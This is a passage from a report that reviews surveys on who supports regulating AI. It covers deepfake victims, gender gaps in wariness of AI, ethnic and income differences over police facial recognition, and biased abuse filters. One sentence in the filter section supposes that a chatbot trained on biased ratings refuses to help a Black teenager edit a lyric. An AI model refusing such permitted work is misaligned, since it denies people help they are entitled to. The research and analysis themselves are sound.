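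Other proposals made on victims' behalf have the same limitation. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, argue for adding restorative justice to technical fixes and punishment, so that an offender might, for example, acknowledge the harm and apologise. Their evidence is a survey of the general public, so it can't show how many victims would accept an apology. Crest Advisory urges companies to find out what outcomes victims want after reporting, which suggests companies don't yet know.

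Crest opened an anonymous survey for adults depicted in sexual deepfakes, and the Revenge Porn Helpline's *Have you been affected by sexual intimate deepfakes* invited people to take part. But the survey has no comparison group, and its purpose is to improve police guidance.

### Seeing deepfakes and worrying about their effect on others

People who have only seen deepfakes are much easier to study than people targeted by them, and in Switzerland they were no more supportive of regulation than other residents. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) surveyed 1,361 residents in September 2023 for *Support for deepfake regulation*. They measured support on a scale from 1 to 7 by averaging answers to four statements, two in favour of a ban and two in favour of regulation by government or by internet companies. The mean was 5.1.

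The researchers had predicted that people with experience of deepfakes would be more supportive. They gave respondents one point each for having heard of deepfakes, seen them, shared them and made them. With other factors held constant, each extra experience point was associated with 0.09 points less support. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 0.03, so the true figure could well be zero. How often people came across deepfakes on social media, messaging apps and video sites made no detectable difference either.

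The "experience" index doesn't measure whether respondents had been targeted by a deepfake. About 57% had heard of deepfakes and 49% had seen one, while under 3% had made one, so the index mostly separates people who knew about deepfakes from people who didn't. It also counts people who have made deepfakes as more experienced than people who have only seen them. The result is decent evidence that encountering deepfakes doesn't increase support for stricter rules, but it isn't evidence about victims' views.

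The main purpose of the study was to test the third-person effect. Respondents did think that deepfakes influenced other people's opinions more than their own, giving an average of 4.7 out of 7 for the Swiss population and 3.5 for themselves. To test whether such beliefs go with support for rules, the researchers used a regression of this form:

support = a + b₁(others) + b₂(self) + b₃(others × self) + other factors.

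If people want rules because they worry about others, b₁ should be positive. If support is highest among people who think deepfakes influence both themselves and others, which researchers call a second-person effect, b₃ should be positive too.

The estimate for b₁ was 0.07, a weak but statistically significant link. Going from the lowest possible answer about others to the highest adds only about 0.4 points of support. The estimates for b₂ (−0.04) and b₃ (0.02) were not significant.

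Women may differ from men. In an unplanned further analysis, Vogler and colleagues found that b₃ was about 0.05 for women and close to zero for men, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). They suggest that the threat of deepfake pornography might explain it. But the pattern looks rather fragile in the published coefficients. Women who thought themselves more influenced were more supportive only if they rated the influence on others at about 6 or higher, and were less supportive otherwise. Women who gave low answers to both questions were also fairly supportive.

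A bigger problem with reading this as an effect of exposure is that respondents were asked whether deepfakes influence their own opinions. A woman who is sure that no fake video could change her vote may still be afraid of appearing in one.

Vogler and colleagues measured that fear separately, by asking whether people saw deepfakes as a problem for their privacy and were afraid that someone would make one of them. Women averaged 4.22 and men 3.88. People with more of this fear supported regulation more, but each point of fear added only 0.07 points of support. The gap of 0.34 between women and men therefore corresponds to a difference in support of only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Fear for the news media and the economy had a much stronger link with support, at 0.33 and 0.26 per point. This fits the older finding that a personal stake often predicts people's policy views poorly.

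But these questions covered deepfakes in general, including fake news and fraud. Someone's fear of being depicted could affect her views on undressing apps much more than her views on a law about political videos.

### Women and men during the Grok scandal

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs and post the results on X. For *Social media polling* (2026), Ipsos asked 1,088 British adults aged 18 to 75 about three possible government responses in an online survey between 16 and 19 January.

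| Measure | Women in favour | Men in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it illegal to create or request such images | 81% | 72% | 9 points |
| Fine a platform that allows users to share them | 75% | 72% | 3 points |
| Ban a platform that allows users to share them | 72% | 62% | 10 points |

If about half the sample were women, the margin of error on each gap is 5 to 6 points, so the gaps on criminalisation and on the ban are probably real, while the gap on fines could easily be zero. The fine was also a substantial penalty, which Ipsos described as at least £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was larger.

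The gap between women and men differs across the three measures, which suggests that women don't simply want more restriction of every kind. One possible reason is that the measures affect different people. A fine falls on a company, a ban would take a platform away from everyone who uses it, and a criminal offence could apply to the user himself. Men may be more reluctant to support measures when they can imagine losing something. The poll can't test this, and with around 540 people of each sex, some of the variation between the gaps may be chance.

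Ipsos also asked about protecting adults from harmful content on social media. Women were 8 points more likely than men to think the government wasn't going far enough, and the gap was the same for the companies. Women and men thus differed about as much over harmful content in general as over intimate images, even though women are much more prominent as targets of the images in the scandal. A general difference in how women and men view online harm could produce most of the gap over intimate images.

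### Why people who are less exposed agree

Most men supported all three measures. The gap between women and men was widest on the platform ban, at 10 points, which is about a seventh of women's total support. Whatever makes women more supportive adds to support that both sexes share.

People can want sexual deepfakes banned without having heard of them before. Only 28% of respondents in the ten-country survey knew at least a little about the subject. The rest learned what a deepfake was from a short description in the questionnaire, yet the average respondent in every country leaned towards making each behaviour in the survey a crime. People new to the subject seem to be applying an existing rule about consent to deepfakes. They were a little more lenient towards deepfakes than towards the same acts with real images, and they judged sharing more harshly than viewing.

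The wording of the British poll probably also helped. Ipsos told respondents that AI tools were creating intimate images "of adults and children". In the British survey by Sippy and colleagues, at least 91.8% of respondents were concerned that deepfakes could add to child sexual abuse material. A man who does not expect to be targeted himself may still worry about his daughter. One Australian woman in the ten-country survey wrote that she feared for her daughter's future. Comparing women with men would miss this perceived risk to somebody else.

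Agreeing is also easy in a poll, because nobody has to give anything up. In Crest's survey, Desroches and colleagues found that 92% considered sexual deepfakes harmful, yet most thought having a phone stolen was worse. Only 14% knew about the existing legislation. If a pollster asked people whether police should spend their time on deepfakes or phone theft, victims and the public might well disagree, and the large majorities of January 2026 might shrink.

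About a quarter of Crest's respondents accepted or felt neutral about making, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent. Those who found this acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, watch pornography, hold misogynistic views and feel positive about AI. Flynn and colleagues cite an American survey in which most people rejected making sexual deepfakes but were more tolerant of searching for and viewing them. Those who accepted making them most often said they saw no harm in it.

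Part of the gender gap may come from men who enjoy the material rather than women who fear it. In the three-country survey that Hedrih describes, 29% of men and 8% of women had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. Among these viewers, men were more likely to feel amused or aroused, and women were more likely to feel empathy with the person depicted. The ten-country results also fit this explanation, because women and men disagreed most about whether viewing should be a crime and least about whether paying someone to make a deepfake of an ordinary person should be.

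Viewing can't account for the whole gap, though. In the ten-country survey, 9.9% of men and 2.8% of women had watched a celebrity deepfake. Even if every viewer had answered that viewing should definitely be legal, and everyone else that it should definitely be a crime, the difference between the sexes would be

(0.099 − 0.028) × 4 ≈ 0.28 points,

about half of the 0.58 that Umbach and colleagues found. The rest has to come from men who don't watch such videos, or at least don't admit to it, and who are still less inclined than women to make watching them a crime.

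## Why are women warier of AI than men?

Women and men also disagree about uses of AI unrelated to nude images. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that women were about as likely as men to use chatbots but expected much less good to come from AI.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use AI chatbots | 50% | 47% |
| Use them daily | 27% | 20% |
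| Expect AI to affect them personally for the better over 20 years | 29% | 17% |
| Expect it to affect them personally for the worse | 27% | 33% |
| Expect it to affect society for the better | 22% | 11% |
| Expect it to affect society for the worse | 36% | 43% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |

Men and women have only recently become about equally likely to use chatbots. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used one. Pew has since changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one, but the new wording could account for the narrower gap only if it affected men and women very differently. Men were still more likely than women to say that chatbots helped their productivity (35% versus 25%).

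Women's lower optimism about AI partly reflects uncertainty rather than pessimism. They were 12 points less likely than men to expect AI to have a good effect on them, 6 points more likely to expect a bad effect, and 6 points more likely to be unsure.

Women in California are also less optimistic about AI than men. In *The Gender Trust Gap in AI*, George and Manalese (2025) report that 36% of men and 18% of women thought AI would improve the state's economy, and that 41% of men and 25% of women thought it would support them as informed voters. On nearly every question about the economy and work, more women than men answered "don't know". Political party and region made relatively little difference.

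One common explanation is that AI exposes women as a group to more harm than men. Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023) attributes women's concern mainly to fears about economic security, personal security and "megachange". It points out that women are likely to lose more jobs to AI than men, and that deepfakes mostly target women. But women might also be warier because they know less about AI, or because they judge a risk differently from men who are equally exposed to it.

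### Job losses and bad odds

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues examined both exposure and caution in a study for the journal *PNAS Nexus*. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel, according to *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). They measured caution by asking whether people would prefer $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so people who choose the certain $1,000 do so only to avoid the gamble. The researchers inferred exposure to job loss from people's education and field of work, so they measured group exposure rather than direct victimisation.

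Respondents also rated, from 0 to 10, whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women were about 11% more likely than men to see the risks as greater, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*. That gap is similar in size to the gender gap in attitudes to international trade. Women were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know when asked an open question about AI's benefits.

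In the experiment, participants read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the stated chance that this would have a net positive effect on its workforce. As that chance fell, women's support for the plan dropped faster than men's. When job gains were certain, women and men supported it equally. Magistro attributes the gap to "aversion to uncertainty".

The experiment fits that reading, but it fits others too. Suppose people weigh a possible gain in jobs, G, against a possible loss, L, where p is the chance of the gain and w is how heavily they count the loss:

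support = pG − w(1 − p)L.

If women have a higher w than men, the gap between them is

(w for women − w for men) × (1 − p)L,

which is zero when p is 1 and widens as the odds get worse, as in the experiment. But the gap behaves in the same way if w is equal and women expect a larger L, perhaps because they think they would be the first to go. Greater caution and greater exposure therefore predict the same result.

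If women simply minded not knowing the outcome more than men do, the gap between them should be widest when p is near 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain. It should shrink at lower values, since people can be fairly sure that jobs will go when p is very low. A gap that kept widening as p fell would suggest that women give more weight to the bad outcome itself.

Other details favour caution over exposure as the explanation. A guaranteed net gain in jobs reassured women at least as much as men, even though some workers can still lose their jobs when the total rises. If women expected to be those workers, the guarantee should have reassured them less, although few respondents may have thought that hard about the word "net". Women also saw AI as riskier than men in similar jobs did, whether those jobs were highly complementary to AI or at risk of automation (Fortune, 2026). If the danger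 of losing work produced the whole gap, the gap should be small or absent among people whose work AI complements.

Exposure may still contribute. Education and occupation are crude measures of exposure, and a woman and a man in the same field can have very different job security. The researchers credit both causes. Their experiment measured support for an employer's plan, and someone who dislikes the plan may not want a law against it.

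### Knowledge, worry and use

Women report knowing less about AI than men do. In Pew's survey, 55% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about it, and 22% of men and 15% of women felt very or extremely confident using chatbots. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* finds that women are more anxious about AI, and suggests that stereotypes discouraging women from technical fields may be one reason.

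Unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main cause. Pew notes that surveys of AI experts also find women more negative than men, even though experts know the technology well. Among the American public, women have nearly caught up with men in using chatbots but remain much less optimistic about AI.

Women may use AI less because they worry about it, rather than worry because they use it less. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed 9,172 responses to a UK government survey from 2023 and 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was wider among people who saw AI as a risk to the environment (9.3 points) or to mental health (16.8 points).

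The researchers also combined worries about mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs into one index. They used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict who used AI frequently. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the index was the second most useful predictor for women but only the fifth for men. Among people aged 36 to 50, it was the most useful for both women and men. The models predicted frequent use modestly well overall, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

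Because the survey questioned different people each year, Stephany and Duszynski matched respondents from 2023 with similar ones from 2024. Among young women, AI use rose from 14% to 34% in matches where the later respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society. Among young men, the rise was smaller, from 22% to 38%, and could have been due to chance. In matches where the later respondent reported understanding AI better, use clearly rose only among men, so training alone might widen the gender gap in use among young people. Matching can't show that optimism leads women to use AI, because women who start using it for other reasons may then become more optimistic.

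Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's lower use of AI may be a reasonable response to unresolved harms rather than a lack of skill or confidence. But their figures leave much of the gap unexplained. Men were 5.3 points more likely than women to use AI weekly in the whole sample, and 4.7 points more likely among people who were optimistic about its effect on society. If worry about AI's effect on society explained most of the gap, the gap should have been much smaller among the optimists.

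Their most striking figure, a 45.7-point gap among people who understood AI well and saw it as a risk to mental health, also calls for caution. The researchers reported combinations with as few as 50 people. With 25 women and 25 men, the margin of error on a gap can reach 28 points. Among people who worried about both mental health and jobs, the gap was only 6 points, which is hard to explain if each added worry deters women more than men.

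### Why the gap disappears over regulation

Although women are warier of AI than men, they may not be more supportive of regulating it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, women's and men's support for regulation differed by an estimated 0.01 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.12. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that party predicted officials' support for AI regulation but gender did not.

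Very high support could hide a gap between women and men, as it can between victims and the public. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues found in *Preliminary Survey Results* that 91% of people in Europe and the United States agreed that AI "requires careful management", which leaves women and men little room to differ on that question.

But the seven-country question did leave room for differences between groups to show. People over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35, and people with high education scored 0.66 points higher than those with low education. A more strongly worded question gave much the same result for gender. In September 2023, Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, asked 2,864 people in Spain and Germany whether they supported "much stricter" oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. About 63% did. On a five-point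 scale, women averaged 3.87 and men 3.82 in Spain, and women 3.84 and men 3.71 in Germany. The German difference is small but probably real, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

Another possibility is that the statistics hide a gap. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate compares women and men who see AI as equally risky. If women want more regulation because they see more risk, that comparison removes the very difference it is meant to find. Their other results suggest how much could be missing. People who saw AI as mainly a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as mainly an opportunity. If 10% of women moved from the second group to the first, women's average would rise by

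0.10 × 0.63 ≈ 0.06 points.

Lower knowledge of AI among women would have the opposite effect. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher, so if women were 10 percentage points less likely to do so, their average would fall by about 0.03 points. The difference in knowledge would then hide a gap between women and men of a few hundredths of a point.

Caution may explain much of the gap in attitudes to AI, but it can explain little of the gap in support for regulation. In Vesely and Kim's surveys, support for oversight was only 0.10 to 0.13 standard deviations higher among people who were one standard deviation less willing to take risks. Even if women were half a standard deviation more cautious than men, that would raise their support by only about 0.07 points on the five-point scale. Choices between lotteries, the kind of measure Borwein and Magistro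 used, did not reliably predict support for oversight.

The better explanation is that wariness and support for regulation are different things. A man who expects AI to make the economy grow can agree that it requires regulation, perhaps because he thinks clear rules would help companies sell it. Respondents in the seven-country survey rated even rules meant to promote innovation above the midpoint on average. A woman who fears AI and a man who is excited by it could both agree that it requires regulation while having opposite rules in mind.

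Wary people can also respond without asking for a law. They can avoid the product, or say they don't know what should happen, as women in California did more often than men. Women there also don't trust government use of AI more than men do. George and Manalese found that 8% of women and 16% of men supported government use of AI for decisions about them or their community. Women's wariness also didn't make them keener on compulsory AI education in schools, which 38% of women and 53% of men supported.

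Women and men might differ on what AI regulation should achieve even if they want the same amount of it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who thought the consequences of AI were unpredictable more strongly preferred safety over innovation. If women are less certain than men about those consequences, they may also favour safety more. But the published comparisons cover ideology, trust, knowledge and social position, and don't report women's and men's choices separately.

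### Questions that name an offence

Women and men differ more clearly when a question describes a specific wrong and remedy, as they did over criminal penalties and platform bans in the British poll on sexual deepfakes. Looking at other kinds of abuse can help show whether such gaps are confined to sexual harm.

Im, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2022), in *Women's Perspectives on Harm and Justice after Online Harassment*, surveyed 3,993 people in 14 regions, including Mongolia, Cameroon, Austria and the United States, in 2020 and early 2021. Respondents imagined scenarios, none involving AI, in which someone had shared sexual photos taken without their permission, spread malicious rumours about them, sent them malicious messages from fake accounts, or insulted them on social media. They rated four kinds of harm, such as damage to their psychological wellbeing or their family's reputation, and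 seven possible responses by the platform.

Women rated the harm higher than men did in all 16 combinations of scenario and type of harm. The table shows the difference between women's and men's ratings, in points on a five-point scale, for psychological harm and three of the responses. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Scenario | Psychological harm | Ban the person | Remove the content | Pay the target |
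|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual photos | +0.41 | +0.13 | +0.06* | −0.11 |
| Malicious rumours | +0.35 | +0.12 | +0.07* | −0.19 |
| Malicious messages | +0.35 | +0.09 | +0.02* | −0.21 |
| Insults | +0.31 | +0.21 | +0.12 | −0.08* |

The gap between women and men in perceived harm is widest for sexual photos, but it is nearly as wide for rumours and messages, so women's greater concern extends beyond the abuse that most obviously targets them. Women also favoured bans and public apologies more than men did in every scenario. Im and colleagues also highlight removal in their summary, but women's stronger preference for it was clear only for insults.

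Women saw more harm than men did, but even here the two differed much less in what they wanted done. For sexual photos, the gap in perceived psychological harm was about three times the gap in support for bans. This may be partly because removal and bans were among the most popular responses with both men and women, leaving less room for a difference. The gap in support for bans was largest for insults, which respondents rated the least harmful, perhaps because more men thought a ban excessive.

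Women were also less keen than men on payment from the platform. Im and colleagues suggest that victims may care more about stopping the abuser than about compensation, which would fit the preference for bans. However, these respondents were only imagining themselves as victims, and the analysis did not separate people who had actually experienced harassment from everyone else.

Some of the difference may have more to do with values than with exposure. People who agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce were less supportive of the response in 18 of the 28 combinations of scenario and response. In the sexual-photos scenario, this belief was associated with 0.39 points less support for banning the offender, while being a woman was associated with 0.13 points more. On those estimates, a man who rejected the belief would support a ban more strongly than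 a woman who held it.

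## Do ethnic minorities and people on low incomes favour tighter limits?

Ethnic minorities and people on low incomes in Britain are warier than others of some uses of AI, but that doesn't make them keener on regulating AI in general. Black and Asian people worry more than the public as a whole about police facial recognition but think better of chatbots. People on low incomes see less net benefit in AI and are less likely than better-off people to say that laws would make them more comfortable with it.

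The most detailed evidence comes from the 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its respondents came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) had recruited at random. The researchers invited extra people from groups that surveys tend to miss. The respondents included 433 Asian people, 198 Black people, 1,319 people on low incomes (a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size) and 962 people with low digital skills. Many belonged to more than one of these groups. The researchers weighted the answers so that the extra respondents wouldn't distort the national figures.

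### Wary of police cameras, hopeful about chatbots

The survey asked about eight separate uses of AI, and ethnic differences ran in opposite directions for different uses.

| | Black people | Asian people | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about police facial recognition | 57% | 52% | 39% |
| Worried that police will rely on it too heavily | 66% | 58% | 57% |
| Worried that it will lead to false accusations | 62% | 61% | 54% |
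| See large language models, such as ChatGPT, as beneficial | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The survey report gives inconsistent figures for worry about false accusations. Its summary gives 66% for Black people and 62% for Asian people, while the detailed results give the figures in the table and report the 66% for police over-reliance instead. In both versions, Black and Asian people are more worried than the public. The margin of error is about 7 points for Black respondents and 5 for Asian respondents, so the gaps in overall concern are too large to be chance, but some gaps in specific worries could be.

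Black people were also more concerned about AI that assesses who is eligible for welfare benefits (71%, compared with 59% of the public). But people can be concerned about a use of AI and still think it is beneficial. Among the public as a whole, 91% thought facial recognition was beneficial for policing, including many of the 39% who were concerned about it.

To combine the two answers, the researchers calculated a net benefit score for each person:

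net benefit = perceived benefit − concern.

Both answers are on four-point scales, so the score runs from −3 to +3. Someone who finds a technology "very beneficial" and is "fairly concerned" about it scores 1. The public's average score was 1.34 for detecting cancer risk from scans, 1.17 for police facial recognition, 0.38 for large language models and −0.56 for mental health chatbots.

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, used the same survey to estimate how ethnicity and income affect the score, holding age, education, digital skills and political views constant. The table shows the difference each characteristic makes, comparing Black and Asian people with everyone else, and people on low incomes with people on higher incomes. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

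| Use of AI | Black | Asian | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.24 |
| Welfare eligibility | −0.20* | +0.16* | −0.35 |
| Loan repayment risk | −0.03* | +0.05* | −0.16 |
| Cancer risk | −0.16* | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Large language models | +0.69 | +0.28 | −0.17 |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.47 | +0.38 | −0.15 |
| Robotic care assistants | +0.18* | +0.51 | −0.23 |
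| Driverless cars | +0.09* | +0.25* | −0.26 |

People on low incomes have lower scores for every use. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that they may fear biased decisions about benefits or loans. The large gap for welfare fits that explanation, but the gap is bigger for cancer scans than for loans, and cancer scans have no obvious bias against the poor. People on low incomes were also slightly less concerned than the public about large language models (42% compared with 47%). Their score for these models is lower because they see less benefit in them. A lower score can therefore mean that people expect little gain from a technology, rather than harm.

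The result for Black people and facial recognition is uncertain. Because there were so few Black respondents, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.67, and it was no longer statistically significant in the Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis, which held different characteristics constant. The difference is also modest. Subtracting 0.36 from the public's average of 1.17 leaves a positive score of 0.81, so a typical Black respondent probably still sees more benefit than cause for concern. Scores differed more by political views, averaging 0.7 among the most libertarian third of respondents and 1.6 among the most authoritarian third.

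### What facial recognition gets wrong, and for whom

Concern about facial recognition has a basis in test results. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, though, and software has improved since.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a closer test for policing. It evaluates the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. In some searches the database did not contain the volunteer's own photograph, so any match had to be false.

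The rate of false matches depended on the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. At a threshold of 0.8, it produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The test included 60 Black women, so a few faces could have changed their rate a lot, but chance can't explain a difference this large. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false matches.

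A false match harms somebody who has a custody photograph on file and happens to look like the person in the CCTV picture. Suppose police arrested a woman ten years ago and never charged her. If her photograph is still in the database, she could become a suspect in a burglary in a town she has never visited.

A higher threshold reduces this risk but gives detectives fewer leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known of the bias for over a year, and that forces successfully argued against a measure to reduce it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

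In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, defends the system by saying that trained staff check every match and that investigators must look for other evidence before acting. It has also bought a replacement algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. But in November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that the algorithm was still more likely to flag ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays reporting in the Guardian.

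Newer systems can do much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold that some police deployments use, and with 18,000 people on the watchlist, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at this setting, partly because there were so few errors. Even with a watchlist ten times as long, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. At a lower threshold, the differences between ethnic groups were significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable.

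Results from street use pose the same problem. London's Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from 3.1 million images, and eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If half of everyone scanned had belonged to an ethnic minority, chance alone would still produce eight or more such people out of ten about once in 18 times.

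Even perfectly accurate facial recognition software can burden some groups more than others, because officers decide whom to scan. In South Wales, ethnic minorities were 24% of the people whose faces officers scanned by smartphone in 2025, but about 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Relative to arrests, officers scanned them about two and a half times as often as white people, though the figures cover only 271 scans.

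In the United States, false facial recognition matches have sent some people to jail. Police held Randal Reid, of Georgia, for nearly a week, and a Louisiana sheriff's office later agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes how the authorities dropped the charges against a Ms Williams and released her halfway across the country from her home, with no phone or money. She lost her job, and five years later she still fears it could happen again.

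Most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match are Black. However, Robert Dillon, a white crab fisherman from Florida, sued three police agencies in June 2026 over an arrest for a crime in a city he had never visited. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in American government tests, and blames poor police practice as well as bias. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) also criticises officers for treating possible matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

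Automated welfare decisions have harmed many people. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It had used a risk model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Does the harm explain the concern?

So few wrongful arrests are known that a British survey is unlikely to include anyone who has experienced one. The survey results therefore reflect group exposure and perceived risk. They do fit the pattern of harm in one respect. Black and Asian people are warier of facial recognition, which makes more errors on their faces, but more positive about chatbots, a combination that a general dislike of technology wouldn't produce.

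Differences between men and women fit less well with the idea that error rates shape opinion. The national police facial recognition software produced false matches in 3.8% of searches for women and 1.5% for men. But *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025, found that men were significantly more likely than women to oppose police use of the technology. Respondents also could not have been reacting to these error rates, because the Home Office did not publish them until December 2025.

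Trust in the police may matter more. Overall, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among people who didn't trust them at all. White respondents were more likely to support it and Black respondents more likely to oppose it, but the published results don't compare Black and white people who trust the police equally. Someone whom officers have repeatedly stopped for no good reason may object to giving them any new power, however accurate the technology is.

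Concern about AI in welfare decisions is also hard to attribute to experience. It rose from 44% of the British public in 2022–23 to 59% in 2024, but only 18% had ever heard of AI being used for this, so most people were probably judging the idea from the survey's description. People on low incomes may still have relevant experience, such as a benefits office stopping a payment without explaining why. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* reports that people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds are more likely to feel that AI reinforces existing inequalities.

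### From concern to support for limits

Ethnic minorities seem to favour tighter limits on facial recognition. In the Home Office survey, they were more likely to say that officers should never use it to check the identity of people they stop. Asian respondents were more likely to say that police should never use live facial recognition cameras to look for suspects. Overall, 21% of respondents said they would avoid an area with these cameras or consider doing so, and ethnic minorities were more likely to say this.

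Of the 8% who had said live cameras should never be used to find suspects, 54% accepted them for murder when the researchers asked about particular crimes, and only 30% still rejected them for every offence.

Support for regulating AI in general shows no such ethnic pattern. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, people could choose any number of measures that would make them more comfortable with AI. Sippy and colleagues found no significant ethnic differences in how likely people were to choose either laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest or approval by a government regulator. The estimate for Black people is very imprecise. If 72% of other people chose laws, the same share as in the whole public, the share among otherwise similar Black people could be anywhere from about 59% to 82%.

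The income difference is much clearer, and it runs against the idea that people at greater risk want more regulation. The odds of choosing laws were about 1.7 times as high among people on higher incomes as among people on low incomes. If 65% of people on low incomes chose laws, about 76% of otherwise similar people on higher incomes would do so.

Yet in the same survey, 68% of people on low incomes were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public. They may doubt that a law would protect them, perhaps because they have seen other rights go unenforced. The question also asked what would make people comfortable, so those who want AI kept out of the benefits system altogether might have ticked nothing. Or better-off people may have ticked more boxes in general. Graduates and people with digital skills were also more likely to choose both laws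 and a regulator.

### When limits hurt the people they should protect

Restrictions can also harm ethnic minorities. A rule that made chatbots much harder to use would take away something that four in five Black and Asian people in Britain consider beneficial. Stricter facial recognition settings can do less obvious harm by overlooking correct matches. At a threshold of 0.9, which removed all false matches, the police software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Police also use these searches to identify missing people, so a higher threshold could leave more of those who are Black unidentified.

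Automatic filters for abusive language can do more direct damage. Suppose a law requires a social media platform to remove abuse quickly, and the platform trains a model to find it:

1. The platform collects old posts and pays raters to mark each one as abusive or acceptable.
2. Some raters don't know African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, or don't realise that gay people may use "queer" proudly about themselves. They mark friendly posts as abusive.
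3. The model learns to predict the raters' marks. Because dialect and reclaimed insults often appear in posts marked as abusive, it gives other posts containing them a high score, whoever wrote them.
4. The platform chooses a score above which it removes posts. The threat of a large fine gives it a reason to set this score low.
5. Harmless posts by Black and gay users now disappear more often than other people's, while a politely worded racist post may stay up.

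*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found this bias in models trained on widely used collections of rated tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. One model flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. Today's language models can use much more context, but they can learn the same association if developers train them on similar ratings. A chatbot might then refuse to help a Black teenager edit a song lyric written the way he speaks.

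Whether such a filter helps a group overall depends on how much abuse its members receive and how much harmless speech they lose. Suppose Black users write 10,000 harmless posts and receive 100 abusive ones. A filter that catches 80% of the abuse and wrongly removes 4% of the harmless posts would block 80 abusive posts and delete 400 harmless ones. If it wrongly removed 2%, it would delete 200. A Black user could therefore want platforms to remove racist abuse and still oppose this filter.

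## Do workers threatened by AI want it restricted?

Workers who fear losing their jobs to technology are more likely than others to want it slowed down. Working in an occupation that AI could transform is a much weaker predictor of this view, and researchers have hardly studied the policy views of people who have already lost work to AI.

An occupation's estimated exposure to AI is a form of group exposure, a worker's fear for her job is perceived risk, and losing work or pay to AI is direct victimisation. These don't always occur together. A translator may work in a highly exposed occupation and still have more clients than ever, and a warehouse worker can be very worried about AI even if his occupation's estimated exposure is low.

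### What an exposure score measures

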